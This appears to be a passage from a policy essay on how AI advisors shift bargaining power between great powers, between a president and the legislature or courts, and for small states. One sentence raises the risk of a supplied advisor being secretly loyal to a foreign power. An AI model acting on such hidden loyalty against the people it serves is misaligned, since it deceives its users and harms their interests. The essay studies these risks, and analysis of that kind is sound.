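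*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* points out that great powers that feared subjugation have sometimes started preventive wars, which is why sharing an advisor might be worth the drawbacks. But sharing has to be credible. B would want to know that it has the same version as A, and A would worry that B might use the advisor to plan an attack. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that a good outcome often requires agreements that guarantee each government's autonomy, which suggests pairing access with a promise about what the stronger state will not demand.

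### Unequal access inside a state

The same inequality can arise between a president and the institutions that are supposed to check her. Suppose she and the legislature are dividing control over a new security agency, and a deadlock would leave each with 0.4, which is half the control less 0.1 for the delay and the public anger. If her advisor can work out that the legislators whose votes decide the matter would accept as little as 0.4, she gets 0.6, and she can do the same with the next bill.

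Courts make this less dangerous than a dispute between states, because they can hold both sides to a deal. That protection weakens if the president uses her gains to choose the judges or to control the agency that investigates corruption. Each bargain then improves her odds in the next one, and the legislature, like B, expects to grow weaker every year. Judges are also at a disadvantage because a government can test 500 versions of a decree on simulated judges and issue the one most likely to be upheld, while the real judges have only a few clerks and limited time to review it.

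Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* treats exclusive access to the most capable AI systems as a separate danger from secret loyalties. An advisor that is perfectly honest and loyal to the person it serves can still help her escape oversight if nobody else can ask it what she is doing.

Finnveden's suggestion that opposition parties should get the tools at about the same time as governments is a reasonable starting point. A law could require that whenever the executive adopts a new version, the legislature and the highest court receive the same version and a budget to run it. The computing would cost little compared with most ministries. However, the president's copy would have access to embassy cables, while the legislature's would have only public sources such as newspapers. A committee with security clearance would therefore need its own copy connected to classified information, and each extra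 connection would add another place where secrets could leak.

Better advice for the opposition can also make governing harder. The bargaining range exists because a deadlock hurts both sides. If the opposition gains 0.1 from a deadlock instead of losing 0.1, perhaps because voters blame the president, the range shrinks to nothing, and the opposition's advisor would correctly recommend blocking the bill. Equal access to advisors then produces a stalemate even though neither side has made a mistake. That is probably a smaller danger than a president whom nobody can match, though perhaps not during a crisis.

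### Small and poor states

RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that the race between the leading AI powers, above all the United States and China, will intensify. Most states are not in the race. In early versions of "Intelligence Rising", teams with no advanced AI research and no authority over it had few options and rarely affected the outcome much.

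Small states could still gain a great deal from good advice, since many have only a handful of analysts. In the earlier example of a threat that may not be real, an advisor that is right 90% of the time cuts the average loss by 3.8 if it replaces a staff that is right 80% of the time, and by 9.5 if it replaces one that is right only 65% of the time. A trade ministry with four lawyers might see a similar improvement when it negotiates with a delegation of a hundred.

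If a small state would win a war against its neighbour 10% of the time, and war would cost each side 0.1 of the value of what they dispute, the small state can end up with anything from 0 to 0.2 of that value. If only the small state can read the other side, it may get 0.2, and if only the neighbour can, it may get nothing. Advice largely determines where in that range the small state ends up, but does little to raise its chance of winning a war. The small state needs allies to raise that chance, and an advisor might help it find them.

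Small states also have the weakest sources of information. They own few satellites, and chatbots do worse on subjects that only one side has written about and sometimes in smaller languages. An advisor supplied by a large power could be cut off or secretly loyal to that power. If a small state uses an open-weight model, a neighbour can rehearse its plans on an identical copy.

There are at least three ways to share access with them:

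- Developers publish the models, which helps every small state at once but also every aggressor, and leaves the best models out for as long as companies keep them closed.
- A large power lends its advisor to allies, who get high quality and become dependent on the lender.
- Several small states pay for a common service, much like an advisor shared among allies, that runs models from different suppliers and buys commercial satellite images.

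The common service seems the best fit for trade talks, debt negotiations and treaties on AI, where small states often have similar interests and months to prepare. It could publish its forecasts. Forethought's case for spreading such tools widely applies here, since a large neighbour that has to negotiate in front of a well-informed audience may ask for less than its own advisor estimates it could get. In a border crisis, a poor state would probably still rely on whatever an ally is willing to tell it.
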